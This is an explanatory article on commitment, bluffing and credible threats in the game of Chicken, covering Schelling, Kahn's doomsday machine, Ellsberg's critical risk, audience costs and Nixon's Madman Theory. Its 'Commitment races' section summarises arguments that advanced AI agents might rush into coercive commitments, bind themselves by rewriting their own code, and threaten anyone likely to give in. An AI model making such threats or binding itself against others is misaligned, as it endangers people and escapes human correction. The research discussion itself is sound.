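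Column can still do better than swerve if he can bind himself to a plan before row moves. He would choose "always go straight", which gives him 1 and in effect makes him the first mover. If he bound himself to copy row instead, both would swerve and get 0. The copying plan combines a threat (crash if you go straight) with a promise (swerve if you do). Schelling analysed a different game in which one player needs both at once, and noted that such a player must commit to do the opposite of what he would otherwise do in either case. Column would have to make the same kind of commitment to copy row.

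### The steering wheel

Russell's drivers set off at the same time, but a commitment can make one of them the first mover. Herman Kahn gave the classic version in *On Escalation* (1965). His skilful player gets into the car obviously drunk, wears very dark glasses and, once the car is going fast, throws the steering wheel out of the window. Kahn saw that this is a problem if the opponent isn't looking or throws out a steering wheel too.

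Drinking and wearing dark glasses suggest that the driver might not swerve, but only throwing out the steering wheel makes it certain that he won't. Schelling compared commitment to the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine on accidents. Two parties may lose the ability to prevent a collision at different moments, and the last to lose it had the last clear chance. Commitment leaves that chance to the other side, who must know that he has it.

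Giving up a choice works only if the act is irreversible. If the driver has a spare wheel under the seat and his opponent knows it, the opponent can go straight and wait for him to fit it. The house buyer's bet is similarly weak because the person he bet with collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer that person a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling concluded that a contract of this kind often just moves the bargaining to a new person. He suggested betting with many people, since the seller would have to find and pay them all. Clever argument can also undo a commitment. If a union has staked its reputation on a raise in line with productivity, the employer can show that "productivity" has several meanings, which may free the union to accept less. The doomsday machine is the extreme attempt to close every such loophole, because it would retaliate without any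 human decision.

The other driver also has to see the act. Suppose row throws out his wheel on the side that column can't see, and column goes straight 10 percent of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. Row then gets −0.1 on average, the same as with the wheel still in place. Column may prefer not to see it, because if he wears a blindfold and row knows this, row gains nothing by throwing out the wheel. Schelling gives the example of a racketeer who can't sell protection to a customer he can't find at home. But the customer has to be out before the racketeer commits himself, because being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help if the racketeer can no longer withdraw the threat.

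The other side has to understand a commitment as well as see it. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so whoever first says "$16,000, cross my heart" wins. A seller from somewhere else would hear only ordinary haggling and hold out for more, and the sale would fall through. In a real case from 1950, the agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. It hadn't worked out what each country would have received anyway, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the announcement wasn't very convincing.

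Committing yourself after the other side has already done so is disastrous. If column has thrown out his steering wheel, row's best payoff is −1, and throwing out his own wheel gets him −10. Schelling described buyers and sellers who bargain by post, with each offer binding once signed. If two letters cross, both sides are bound to incompatible terms. People who expect threats can protect themselves by committing first. If, before he speaks to the motorist, a police officer writes the licence number on a numbered ticket that nobody can erase, it is too late for the motorist to threaten him.

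Finally, the other driver must still be able to swerve. Schelling mentioned trucks with a sign saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and locks. However firmly a robber commits himself to shooting a driver who doesn't open the doors, the driver can't open them. *The Strategy of Conflict* adds that an enemy being deterred may react "like a trapped lion" if he has no tolerable alternative. Throwing out the wheel is worse than compromise if there is more than one chance in eleven that the other driver can't or won't turn.

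All five conditions are hard to meet at once outside a car. Schelling called it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and said that most of the ways they try are ambiguous or unsure. He also noted that some parties can commit themselves more easily than others. A democratic government, unlike a totalitarian one, may be able to commit itself by arousing public opinion, so that it would lose support at home if it backed down.

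A player who can't commit to one large threat may be able to divide it into small ones. Recipients would hardly believe a government that threatened to end its whole foreign aid programme, since that would hurt both sides. The government can more plausibly threaten to cut a little aid for each small misuse of funds, and the first cuts make the later ones easier to believe. The threatened side can also advance in steps, each too small to justify the one big punishment it has been threatened with. Neither approach is much use in a single game of Chicken, where the only punishment is the crash.

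### What happens when both drivers try

Kahn's second problem is that both drivers may throw out the wheel. To model this separately, suppose that each driver decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to try to lock himself on Straight, and that an attempt succeeds with probability q. If exactly one driver locks himself in, the other swerves. If both do, they crash, and if neither does, both swerve.

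- If one driver tries and the other waits, the one who tries gets 1 with probability q and otherwise 0, an average of q. The one who waits gets −q.
- If both try, they crash with probability q². Each is equally likely to win or to lose, so those payoffs cancel, and each driver's average is −10q².
- If both wait, each gets 0.

Trying is always better against a driver who waits, because q is more than 0. Against a driver who tries, trying is better if q is below 10 percent, because −10q² is then greater than −q.

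| Chance that an attempt works | Trying alone | Waiting while the other tries | Both trying | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.025 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | Borderline |
| 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | Chicken |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −10 | Chicken (the original payoffs) |

If the device for removing the steering wheel is unreliable, trying to use it is the dominant strategy. Both drivers try and get an average payoff slightly below 0, which is worse for each than if neither had tried. If the device is reliable, each driver wants to try only if the other doesn't, so the contest to commit is itself a game of Chicken. When attempts always succeed, this game has exactly the same payoffs as the original, and the drivers face the same problem one step earlier.

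The 10 percent threshold is the break-even point of the ordinary game, because a driver who locks himself in goes straight, and the chance that the other driver has also locked himself in is at most q. With other payoffs, the mixed-equilibrium formula gives the threshold.

Above the threshold, the contest has two lopsided equilibria, in which one driver tries and the other waits, and a mixed one. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver tries with probability 0.1/q, so his chance of being locked on Straight is always 10 percent. With a device that works half the time, for example, each driver tries 20 percent of the time. Because drivers use a better device less often, the crash risk is 1 percent whatever the reliability, the same as in the ordinary mixed equilibrium. Below the threshold, the crash risk is smaller. It is 0.25 percent when q is 5 percent.

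These results assume that two uncommitted drivers both swerve, which may be too hopeful because both swerving isn't an equilibrium of the ordinary game. If they instead play the mixed equilibrium and average a payoff of −0.1, the threshold rises only from 10 to about 10.9 percent. The assumption that neither driver sees the other's attempt to commit matters much more. If one driver's attempt is visible before the other acts, they are playing Chicken in turns and no longer crash.

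Schelling expected the fear of a double commitment to deter people from committing, as it does here when the devices are reliable. He also noticed a painful stage after both sides have committed but before the harm is done. Both sides want to undo the commitments, but they disagree about how, because each way of undoing them produces a different winner.

### Bargainers who lock in their demands

Economists have studied the same problem in bargaining over a sum of money, where there are many possible divisions rather than two actions as in Chicken. Vincent Crawford published the first formal model in 1982. As Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) describes it, two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the sum available, each bargainer privately learns how much he would lose by backing down, then decides whether to stick to his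 demand or concede. If both stick, they get nothing.

Crawford showed that rational bargainers can end up in this position. More surprisingly, when a high cost of backing down is *unlikely*, every equilibrium includes some risk of disagreement. In Dutta's version, where backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole sum, this risk is present whenever the chance of the high cost is below one half. The logic resembles that of the unreliable steering-wheel remover. Each bargainer hopes to be stuck with his demand while the other is free to concede, and the chance that both will be stuck is too small to deter them.

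In a working paper, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2007) got a harsher result with simpler commitments, letting negotiators bind themselves irrevocably at a small cost. The only equilibrium in which both behave alike leads to disagreement with high probability, and in the two pure equilibria one side gets everything. A simplified example shows why. Two people can share 1 unit, and each can pay 0.05 to lock in a demand for all of it. If neither does, they get 0.5 each. If only one does, that person gets 0.95 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets −0.05, which makes it a game of Chicken. The formula for the mixed equilibrium gives a 90 percent chance that each will lock in a demand, and so an 81 percent chance that both will and the unit goes to no one.

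Their 2008 article added commitments that may fail. Each negotiator who attempts one has a fixed probability of being bound to the demand, and otherwise must give it up. In equilibrium both demand everything, so they disagree whenever both attempts succeed, which happens in 25 percent of negotiations if the device works half the time. A more reliable device doesn't deter negotiators as it deters drivers, because they get nothing whether the negotiation fails or they concede. L therefore equals D and the threshold formula gives 100 percent, so trying is the better choice with any device that can fail. The conclusion that conflict is nearly unavoidable therefore doesn't carry over to a game where the crash is far worse than losing.

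Dutta questioned a different assumption, that a side's chance of being stuck with its demand doesn't depend on how much it demands. Suppose one side demands 90 percent. The other would keep only 10 percent by conceding, so he refuses if backing down costs him the equivalent of 20 percent. Against a demand for 60 percent he would keep 40, and the same cost wouldn't stop him from conceding. Demanding more therefore strengthens the opponent's commitment. In Dutta's model, when the costs can take any value in a range and both sides learn them almost exactly before deciding, disagreement disappears under fairly broad conditions, for instance whenever both face the same cost. Drivers in basic Chicken can't moderate their demands this way, because they can only choose Straight or Swerve.

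Other models change how long commitments last or how many parties bargain. In *Tough negotiations* (2014), also by Ellingsen and Miettinen, commitments wear off at random. Both sides start with incompatible demands and wait until one commitment lapses, and the faster commitments lapse, the more equal the final terms. Drivers in Chicken usually don't have time to wait like this. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that with several parties, every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule, while a unanimity rule always leaves at least one inefficient equilibrium.

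People seem to use commitments less aggressively than the models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs divided 12 euros. One person proposed a split and the other accepted or refused. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, responders could first bind themselves to a minimum share, which the proposer saw. Self-interested responders should have demanded 10 euros, but they asked for about half. In another version, both people could bind themselves at the same time. Proposers should have waited, since they could then always propose a split that exactly met the responder's commitment, but they committed themselves anyway, mostly to half.

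In the later rounds, pairs who could commit lost almost no money, while pairs who couldn't kept losing it through refused offers. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this to reciprocity and a concern that both sides should have equal opportunities. An even split of 12 euros is also easy to agree on. If both people commit to taking half, their commitments are compatible, unlike those of two drivers who both commit to Straight.

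### Commitment races

If the first commitment wins, each side has a reason to commit earlier than the other, perhaps before thinking it through. *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, applies this worry to advanced AI. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He argues that these agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and also cowards, because they give in to any believable threat unless their reputation is at stake. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

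To commit first, an agent only has to commit before it learns of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. Once it learns of that commitment, its best choice is to give in. Each agent is therefore tempted to commit while it still knows little, even though both would benefit from learning more. Kokotajlo thinks this pressure is greatest among agents that can work out each other's reasoning, because they can't bluff.

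In his example of how this could go wrong, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying severely but define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are mathematical formulas for a fair division. The Nash solution picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

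Suppose A and B are dividing ten loaves. A can use at most five, and B can use all ten. The Nash solution gives each of them five, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 3⅓ and B 6⅔. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to Kalai–Smorodinsky, they demand 11⅔ loaves between them. Each sees the other as a bully and is already committed to fighting.

In the same essay, Kokotajlo considered the objection that intelligent agents would foresee such a disaster. He answered that the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to see it. Another objection is that humans seldom carry out ruinous threats. He replied that an AI could bind itself far more easily by rewriting its own code, and that some AIs might have little to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He added that humans do fight costly battles, especially where no government can stop them. A third objection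 is that any AI gullible enough to rush into commitments would also fall for many other bad arguments and be harmless. He was less sure how to answer this one, and hoped it was true but didn't want to count on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, objected that the race to commit depends on somebody giving in. Suppose two people must share $10, and one commits to demanding $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. The other can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then yields slightly less than $5 on average, so making it is pointless. In Chicken, the same policy would mean swerving slightly less than 10 times in 11 when the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel. Throwing out the wheel would then yield slightly less than 0 on average, which is worse than compromise.

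This removes the reward for committing if the other driver knows about the policy beforehand and cares about rewards. Otherwise the policy can do worse than swerving. Against a driver whose wheel is already gone, it averages about −1.8, compared with −1 for simply swerving. It isn't subgame perfect, so a driver who wants to follow it has to commit to it before the other driver commits to Straight. Other participants in the discussion objected that an opponent could reason in the same way and commit in advance to punishing anyone who refuses.

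Parfit had already described the awkward consequences. He imagined someone enslaved on a desert island by another person who has a bomb and always fulfils his threats. The slave escapes by making himself into someone who always ignores threats, a sensible change because nobody gains by threatening such a person. Then the bomber forgets this and threatens him over a coconut. The former slave ignores the threat, the bomber carries it out, and both die. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it.

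Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that agents worthy of the name "rational" would probably handle these situations well, but he was less confident that the AIs people build would be among them. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) later proposed a solution for artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The solution originally relied on each side refusing to simulate the other until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author found a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into a disaster. That could help with the 1⅔ loaves that A and B both claim, but not with two drivers who have each thrown out their steering wheel.

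## When does a bluff work?

A bluff works when the other side can't be sure it's a bluff. A bluff is a threat that its maker wouldn't carry out if defied, so a target who recognizes one can safely ignore it. A target who thinks the threat might be real has to weigh the sure loss from giving way against the risk of a crash. In the running example (win 1, compromise 0, lose −1, crash −10), the target should give way once the chance that the threat is real exceeds 2 in 11, or about 18 percent.

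### Why a bluff needs doubt

Suppose row says that he will go straight unless column swerves, and column moves first. If column knows that row is irresolute, he can ignore the threat and win, just as row could ignore column's declaration in the game played in turns. Repeating the threat doesn't help row, because nothing he says changes how bad a crash would be for him. If the drivers choose at the same time, an announcement could in principle pick out one of the two pure equilibria, as a coin toss does, but both drivers can announce that they are going straight.

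In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the published version of a 1959 lecture, the economist Daniel Ellsberg names four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Binding himself or putting up a forfeit changes what the threatener would actually do, as with the steering wheel and the house buyer's bet. The other two change only what the victim believes, so a bluffer can use them too.

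Words alone can matter more in richer games than in Chicken, where the target of a threat can only give way or resist. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, also lets the target realign its alliances, build arms or strike first. A threat may then turn the target into a better-armed enemy. This gives a state that wouldn't carry out the threat a reason to keep quiet, so the target can learn something from hearing one. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, gets a similar result when two issues are in dispute at once, probably because insisting on one issue may mean giving up the chance of winning the other.

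### Critical risk

Let p be the chance that the threat is real. If column gives way, he gets L for certain. If he resists, he gets W with probability 1 − p, because a bluffer swerves, and D with probability p. Resisting is better when

(1 − p)W + pD > L, or p < (W − L) / (W − D).

The fraction on the right is column's *critical risk*, the highest probability of disaster he will accept rather than give way. In the running example it is (1 + 1) / (1 + 10) = 2/11.

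The break-even point in the ordinary game was lower, at 10 percent, because a driver who swerved might still get a compromise. A target who gives in to a threat gets −1 for certain, so he has more reason to resist. If a bluffer who is defied merely withdraws the threat and both sides return to the compromise, C replaces W in the formula and column's critical risk is also 10 percent.

A player's critical risk is low when he would gain little by resisting compared with what he would lose in a disaster. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, explains in these terms why the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956. Western governments only had to think the Soviet Union likely enough to fight that Hungary wasn't worth the risk. They didn't have to believe that the Soviet Union was stronger or would suffer less in a war.

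The term comes from Ellsberg's blackmail lecture, where it applied to the victim of a threat. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, also applies it to Soviet leaders who must either wait or launch an all-out nuclear attack. If they wait, there may be no war, or the United States may strike them first. If they value no war at 100, striking first at 40 and being struck first at 0, waiting is better as long as they think an American strike is less than (100 − 40) / (100 − 0) = 60 percent likely.

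Ellsberg used this to criticise a proposal to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would hardly make striking first less attractive to the Soviet Union, because Soviet forces could destroy them on the ground. But they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union. If the Soviet payoff from being struck first falls from 0 to −50, the Soviet critical risk falls from 60 to 40 percent. Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect an American strike, since the missiles would make striking first more attractive to Washington. Ellsberg preferred weapons that an enemy couldn't easily destroy, such as missiles on submarines, because they make striking first less rewarding.

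The fraction has the same form in both cases, with the certain outcome in the place of L. In Ellsberg's nuclear example, the certain outcome comes from attacking, so a high critical risk makes an attack less likely. In a crisis it comes from giving way, so a player with a high critical risk is less likely to back down. Zagare and Slantchev trace a school of crisis bargaining to Ellsberg's model, including the work of Schelling, the political scientist Robert Jervis, and Glenn Snyder with his co-author Paul Diesing, and note that some game theorists harshly criticised the school for abusing the mathematics.

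A threat can raise its target's critical risk. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, report strong evidence that bellicose language from a foreign leader makes a compromise look imposed, which gives the target's leader a political incentive to fight. If the threat's tone raises the column player's loss from giving way from 1 to 3, his critical risk doubles to 4/11, or 36 percent.

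### A bluffing game

Column can use his critical risk to decide when to resist, but he still has to estimate the chance that the threat is real. That chance depends on how often irresolute players bluff, which in turn depends on how often they expect column to give way.

Suppose row is resolute with probability 5 percent, and only row knows whether he is. Row may threaten column or say nothing. If he says nothing, both swerve and get 0. If he threatens and column yields, row gets 1 and column gets −1. If column resists, a resolute row crashes, which gives column −10 but row only −0.5. An irresolute row backs down and gets −2, which is −1 for yielding and −1 for the humiliation, while column gets 1.

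Neither constant bluffing nor constant honesty is stable. If every irresolute row made threats, only 5 percent of threats would be real, which is below column's critical risk of 18 percent. Column would always resist, and bluffers would get −2 instead of 0. If only resolute rows made threats, column would always yield, so an irresolute row could get 1 by bluffing.

The equilibrium lies between them. Column is indifferent between yielding and resisting only if exactly 2 in 11 threats are real, which means 4.5 bluffs for each real threat. Resolute rows make threats in 5 percent of games, so bluffs must occur in 22.5 percent. An irresolute row therefore bluffs with probability 0.225 / 0.95, or about 24 percent. He is indifferent between bluffing and staying quiet only if bluffing has an average payoff of 0. If column yields with probability y, that means y − 2(1 − y) = 0, so y is two-thirds.

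In 1,000 encounters, the average results are:

| Row's type | No threat | Threat, column yields | Threat, column resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute (50) | 0 | 33 | 17 crashes |
| Irresolute (950) | 725 | 150 | 75 called bluffs |

So about 1.7 percent of encounters end in a crash. In each one, Row's threat was genuine, but Column resisted because most threats are bluffs.

The possibility of bluffing hurts column and the resolute rows, and it doesn't help the irresolute rows. If column could see which type he was facing, he would yield to the 50 resolute rows and nobody would crash. He would lose 0.05 on average instead of 0.275, and resolute rows would always win, getting 1 instead of an average of 0.5. Irresolute rows average 0 either way, because the gains from their 150 successful bluffs exactly offset the losses from their 75 failed ones.

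In the one other equilibrium, column assumes every threat is a bluff and resists, so even a resolute row makes no threats. Many theorists would reject this equilibrium because column should suspect that an unexpected threat is real. A resolute row gains from making a threat if column yields more than a third of the time, while an irresolute row gains only if column yields more than two-thirds of the time.

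All this assumes that resolute players are rare. If 20 percent of row players were resolute, which is above column's critical risk, every irresolute row player could bluff every time and column would still yield. A worse crash also helps bluffers, which counts against the expectation that fear of disaster discourages threats. If column lost 1,000 in a crash, his critical risk would be only 0.2 percent, and a 5 percent chance that row was resolute would be more than enough to make him yield.

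### When humiliation turns a bluff into a commitment

The penalty for humiliation affects how often bluffs succeed but not how often people try them. O'Neill objected to this feature of mixed equilibria.

| Extra cost of humiliation | Irresolute row bluffs | Column yields | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 24% | 67% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 24% | 90% | 0.5% |
| More than 9 | Every threat is real | 100% | 0% |

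Once humiliation lowers his payoff by more than 9, an irresolute row who has made a threat would rather crash than back down, like the driver who stakes that much on not swerving. The threat commits him, as throwing out the steering wheel would, so he is no longer bluffing. If column knows this and can still swerve, column yields, so any row can win by making a threat.

Governments may be able to do this in front of their own voters. *Audience costs* are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) models a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and audience costs grow as the public confrontation continues.

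Suppose the humiliation of backing down grows by 3 a week for Red and by 1 for Blue. A government would rather fight than back down once this figure passes 9. Red reaches that point after just over three weeks, when Blue can still retreat for more than five weeks, so Blue should give way. If the humiliation grows equally fast for both, they may pass 9 at about the same time, and then neither can retreat.

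Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is always less likely to back down. In his model, military strength and the value of the stakes have no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both sides took them into account when deciding to enter it. He also expected that democracies could signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

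In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) compares two ways for leaders to show that they are serious, which he calls *tying hands* and *sinking costs*. A leader ties his hands by making it worse for himself to back down if the other side defies him, as with a public promise to fight. He sinks costs by spending something up front that he can't get back, such as the money to mobilise troops. Sunk costs don't change whether he would later rather fight or give way, so they can only show that he cared enough to incur them.

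Suppose row has to give up 1 before he can make a threat. An irresolute row can't win more than 1, so he no longer gains by bluffing. A resolute row gains nothing either if winning is worth only 1 to him, so the upfront loss separates the two types only if resolute players value winning more. If winning is worth 3 to them, they still gain 2. A leader who ties his hands instead loses less, because he gives up nothing if his threat succeeds.

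Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He also found that leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either kind of signal. Leaders do bluff in the game above because humiliation lowers their payoff by a fixed 1, whereas Fearon's leaders choose how large a penalty to create.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) adds installment costs, which a state incurs over time after the signal, and reducible costs, which it incurs at once but may partly recover later. Actual measures often combine several types of cost. Mobilising an army costs money immediately, makes a retreat more embarrassing and makes a war easier to fight.

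### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

Audience costs are hard to observe, as the political scientist Kenneth Schultz pointed out in 2001. If they are high, leaders will avoid threats that they might have to abandon, so historians will find few leaders whom voters punished. A lack of punished leaders therefore isn't strong evidence against the theory, but the theory is also hard to test because it predicts that such cases will be rare.

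Survey experiments avoid the problem by using invented crises. Michael Tomz (2007) asked people about hypothetical leaders, some of whom made a threat and didn't follow through. Respondents disapproved of these leaders even after Tomz accounted for their views on the policy, and the reasons they gave included inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence. In similar experiments, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2009) found that disapproval was much weaker if the president said new information had made backing down sensible, which real presidents can nearly always say.

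In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Jack Snyder (not Glenn) and Borghard (2011) describe both experiments and doubt that they carry over to politics, because a survey draws attention to the broken threat in a way that news coverage may not. They looked instead at crises since 1945, choosing cases that the theory should have explained easily. The clearest evidence would have been a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through. They found no clear case of this.

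One reason is that leaders rarely tie their hands. Snyder and Borghard cite Snyder and Diesing's study of twentieth-century crises, which found no threats that committed a government to something it wasn't already committed to. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". Most also had an excuse ready, such as claiming that the opponent's action wasn't quite what they had warned against, or that a boycott counted as carrying out the threat.

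Snyder and Diesing also found that pure bluffs were extremely rare. This conflicts with the bluffing game, in which 225 of every 275 threats are bluffs. Bluffs may be rare partly because a vague warning is safer for a leader who doesn't yet know how the other side will react. He can learn from the response without being caught bluffing. Fearon acknowledged that leaders often make ambiguous threats and then back down, which his 1997 model doesn't predict.

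It is also hard to tell a public that dislikes broken threats from one that simply wanted a tough policy. When Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, on the Nile, in 1898, the British government published its hard-line diplomatic letters in what looks like an attempt to tie its own hands. But the public was already furious with France and wanted strong action.

In 1959, the Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his government's letters to China about their disputed border, and three years later the two countries fought a war. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that Nehru had become trapped by the nationalism he stirred up. Snyder and Borghard reply that Indians saw China as an aggressor and expected to win, and that Nehru moved troops forward after public interest in the border had died down.

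Fearon's argument also depends on the target seeing that the leader's voters would punish a retreat, and the target may not see this. In the 1959 crisis over Tibet, Mao apparently took criticism in the Indian press as a sign that the Indian government supported the Tibetan rebels. If so, he misunderstood a free press too badly to judge how much backing down would hurt Nehru politically.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012. The encyclopedia entry *Audience cost* reports that he examined a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence that audience costs had an effect. Case studies like these are stronger evidence against the claim that audience costs are usually decisive than against the claim that they discourage leaders from making empty threats.

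Statistical studies are more favourable to Fearon's theory. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) studied attempts to stop an attack on an ally, using a model in which each side has private information about its own payoffs. Democratic defenders were more likely to fight for the ally, as the theory predicts. But democracies might fight more often for other reasons, such as choosing allies they care more about.

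Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated each country's audience costs from its behaviour in disputes between 1993 and 2007, without assuming that democracies have higher ones. They then used the estimated model to predict the effect of raising one country's audience costs, taking each side of every pair of countries in turn. In 78 percent of these cases, the country would stand firm more often, and in 75 percent its opponent would concede more often. The country would also start more disputes in 81 percent of cases, but its opponents would start fewer, and on balance the world would be more peaceful.

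Regime type predicted audience costs only moderately well. Democracies with an established rival had roughly the same audience costs as autocracies with legal rules for removing the leader, such as China. A free press raised these costs considerably.

These percentages come from a fitted model and depend on its assumptions. The model counts any cost of backing down before the opponent does as an audience cost, whether or not the leader had made a threat. The percentages therefore don't contradict Snyder and Borghard, who agree that voters care about national honour and dislike weak leaders, but doubt that they care much about the broken threat itself. In Chicken, either cost can turn a bluff into a commitment, but a leader can create that commitment by speaking only if voters punish the broken threat.

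### Pretending to be mad

A leader who can't or won't give up the option to swerve might try to seem like someone who would crash anyway. In the bluffing game, he only has to convince the target that the chance he would crash is above 18 percent. In Schelling's example, a man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

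Ellsberg titled another of his 1959 lectures "The Political Uses of Madness", according to the *Decision Theory* page on his website. His main example was Hitler. In a different lecture, he argued that the decision to abandon Czechoslovakia depended on Hitler's determination to carry out his threats, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin*. According to an article published by the American Mathematical Society, Ellsberg repeated two of the lectures in Henry Kissinger's seminar at Harvard, and they are said to have influenced Kissinger, who later became Richard Nixon's national security adviser.

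According to the memoirs of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon named the strategy the "Madman Theory" and wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969, he secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces and had bombers carrying nuclear weapons fly patrols toward the Soviet Union. He hoped that Soviet leaders would notice and put pressure on Hanoi. North Vietnam didn't give way, and American troops kept fighting until 1973.

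The bluffing game helps explain several weaknesses of this strategy. If pretending to be mad has no downside, every irresolute leader will do it, and the target will learn nothing from it. A madman also has trouble convincing his opponent that he will stop if the opponent yields. Suppose column thinks there is a 10 percent chance that row will crash into him even if he yields. Yielding is then worth −1.9 on average instead of −1, and column's critical risk rises from 18 to 26 percent, so he is harder to intimidate.

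In a nuclear crisis, seeming mad can provoke an attack. Under the payoffs in the example of a Soviet first strike, Soviet leaders would have a reason to attack first if an American president convinced them that he was more than 60 percent likely to attack.

In a 2019 article, the political scientist Roseanne McManus examined which kinds of apparent madness help a leader. She distinguished leaders who seem to calculate rationally but have extreme preferences from leaders who seem not to weigh consequences at all, and madness about a particular situation from madness as a general trait. Drawing on the cases of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi, she argued that extreme preferences in a particular situation help most. In Chicken, such a leader is resolute about one dispute, so a target who yields has less reason to fear what he will do next.

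McManus (2021) tested statistically how leaders' perceived madness affected conflicts and found that a reputation for madness generally made them worse at deterring challenges. In crises, it helped or hurt them depending on the conditions. Joshua Schwartz (2023) found somewhat more evidence that seeming mad helps. In a series of survey experiments, it gave leaders a limited advantage over foreign opponents, but it also significantly reduced their support at home, which may cancel out much of that advantage.

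## How can anyone threaten a disaster that would also destroy them?

Someone who would lose less by giving way can't credibly threaten to cause a disaster on purpose. In the running example (win 1, compromise 0, lose −1, crash −10), column can ignore row's threat to crash if he knows row's payoffs, because row would rather lose 1 than 10. But row can hand the decision to a machine that nobody can stop, or start something dangerous that may get out of hand and let column end the danger by giving way.

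Two nuclear powers face the same difficulty if each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. The political scientist Robert Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asks why the two arsenals don't cancel out, since each side can make the other's losses in any war greater than its possible gains.

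### A machine that nobody can stop

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn imagined a *doomsday machine*, a computer wired to sensors and to a device that could kill everyone on Earth. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States, the computer would set off the device without human approval, so the owner's reluctance would no longer matter. Kahn thought the machine would be frightening and hard to get around, but he rejected it because a single failure would kill too many people too automatically.

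A doomsday machine deters only people who know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built one, but a deranged American general sends his bombers to attack before the planned announcement. One bomber gets through and sets off the machine. An earlier announcement would have warned the American government, though perhaps not the general. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) note that the Russians came closest to building a real one. According to the history they cite, David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, the Soviet system left the last decision to a few officers in a bunker, and Soviet leaders kept the system secret.

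Even a machine that never malfunctioned would be dangerous to own, because it would respond even if the other side crossed the line by mistake or one officer crossed it without orders. If the chance of such a crossing is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 39 percent. To protect more things, the owner would have to program in more lines, and each would be another way to set the machine off.

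Schelling argued that threats like this should be no larger than they need to be. A watchdog that is fiercer toward trespassers will probably also bite more innocent visitors. Column's critical risk is 18 percent, so he will yield to a machine that has only a one-in-five chance of firing if he goes straight. Suppose that a machine certain to fire if he goes straight also goes off by accident in 5 percent of contests, and that accidents fall in proportion to the chance of firing. The one-in-five machine then goes off by accident in 1 percent of contests. Column yields to either machine, but row's average payoff is 0.45 with the certain machine and 0.89 with the one-in-five machine.

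### Threats that leave something to chance

Someone making a threat normally has to say that he *will* act. If he says only that he *may*, he admits that he still has a choice, and the other side can guess what he would choose. Schelling described an exception, "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener creates a danger that he can't fully control. Nobody believes a passenger who threatens to capsize a boat unless someone else rows, but a passenger who starts rocking the boat is more persuasive.

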